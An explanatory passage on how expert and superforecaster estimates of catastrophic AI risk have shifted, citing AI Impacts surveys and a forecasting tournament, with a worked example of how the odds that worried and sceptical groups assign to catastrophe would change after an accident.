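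Larger surveys show little change in researchers' typical estimate of the risk. Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In all three years, the median researcher gave a 5 percent chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be "extremely bad", for example human extinction. The median stayed the same even though language models went from a minor research topic to a hugely popular product over that period. But each survey drew new respondents, so individual researchers could have changed their estimates in opposite directions without changing the median.

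Faster progress than expected doesn't settle the disagreement either. In a 2022 tournament run by the same institute, superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and specialists 8.6 percent, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems did so in July 2025. The sceptics had been more wrong about this result, but when the institute checked the tournament's short-term forecasts that year, it found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy and how worried they were about extinction.

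Up to 2023, the typical estimate of the risk of catastrophe did not change, and the two camps still disagreed widely. All of these estimates predate the 2026 accidents, so they can't show how the accidents changed anyone's mind.

The updating rule suggests that later surveys could show a wider gap between worried and sceptical groups after an accident, even if both interpret it the same way. Suppose both groups in the 2023 study had accepted the first observer's rates, so that an accident multiplied their odds by five. The worried group's estimate would have risen from 20 to 56 percent and the sceptics' from 0.12 to 0.6 percent, widening the gap from 20 to 55 percentage points. The sceptics would have needed more than three such accidents, all independent, to become as worried as the other group was at the start.
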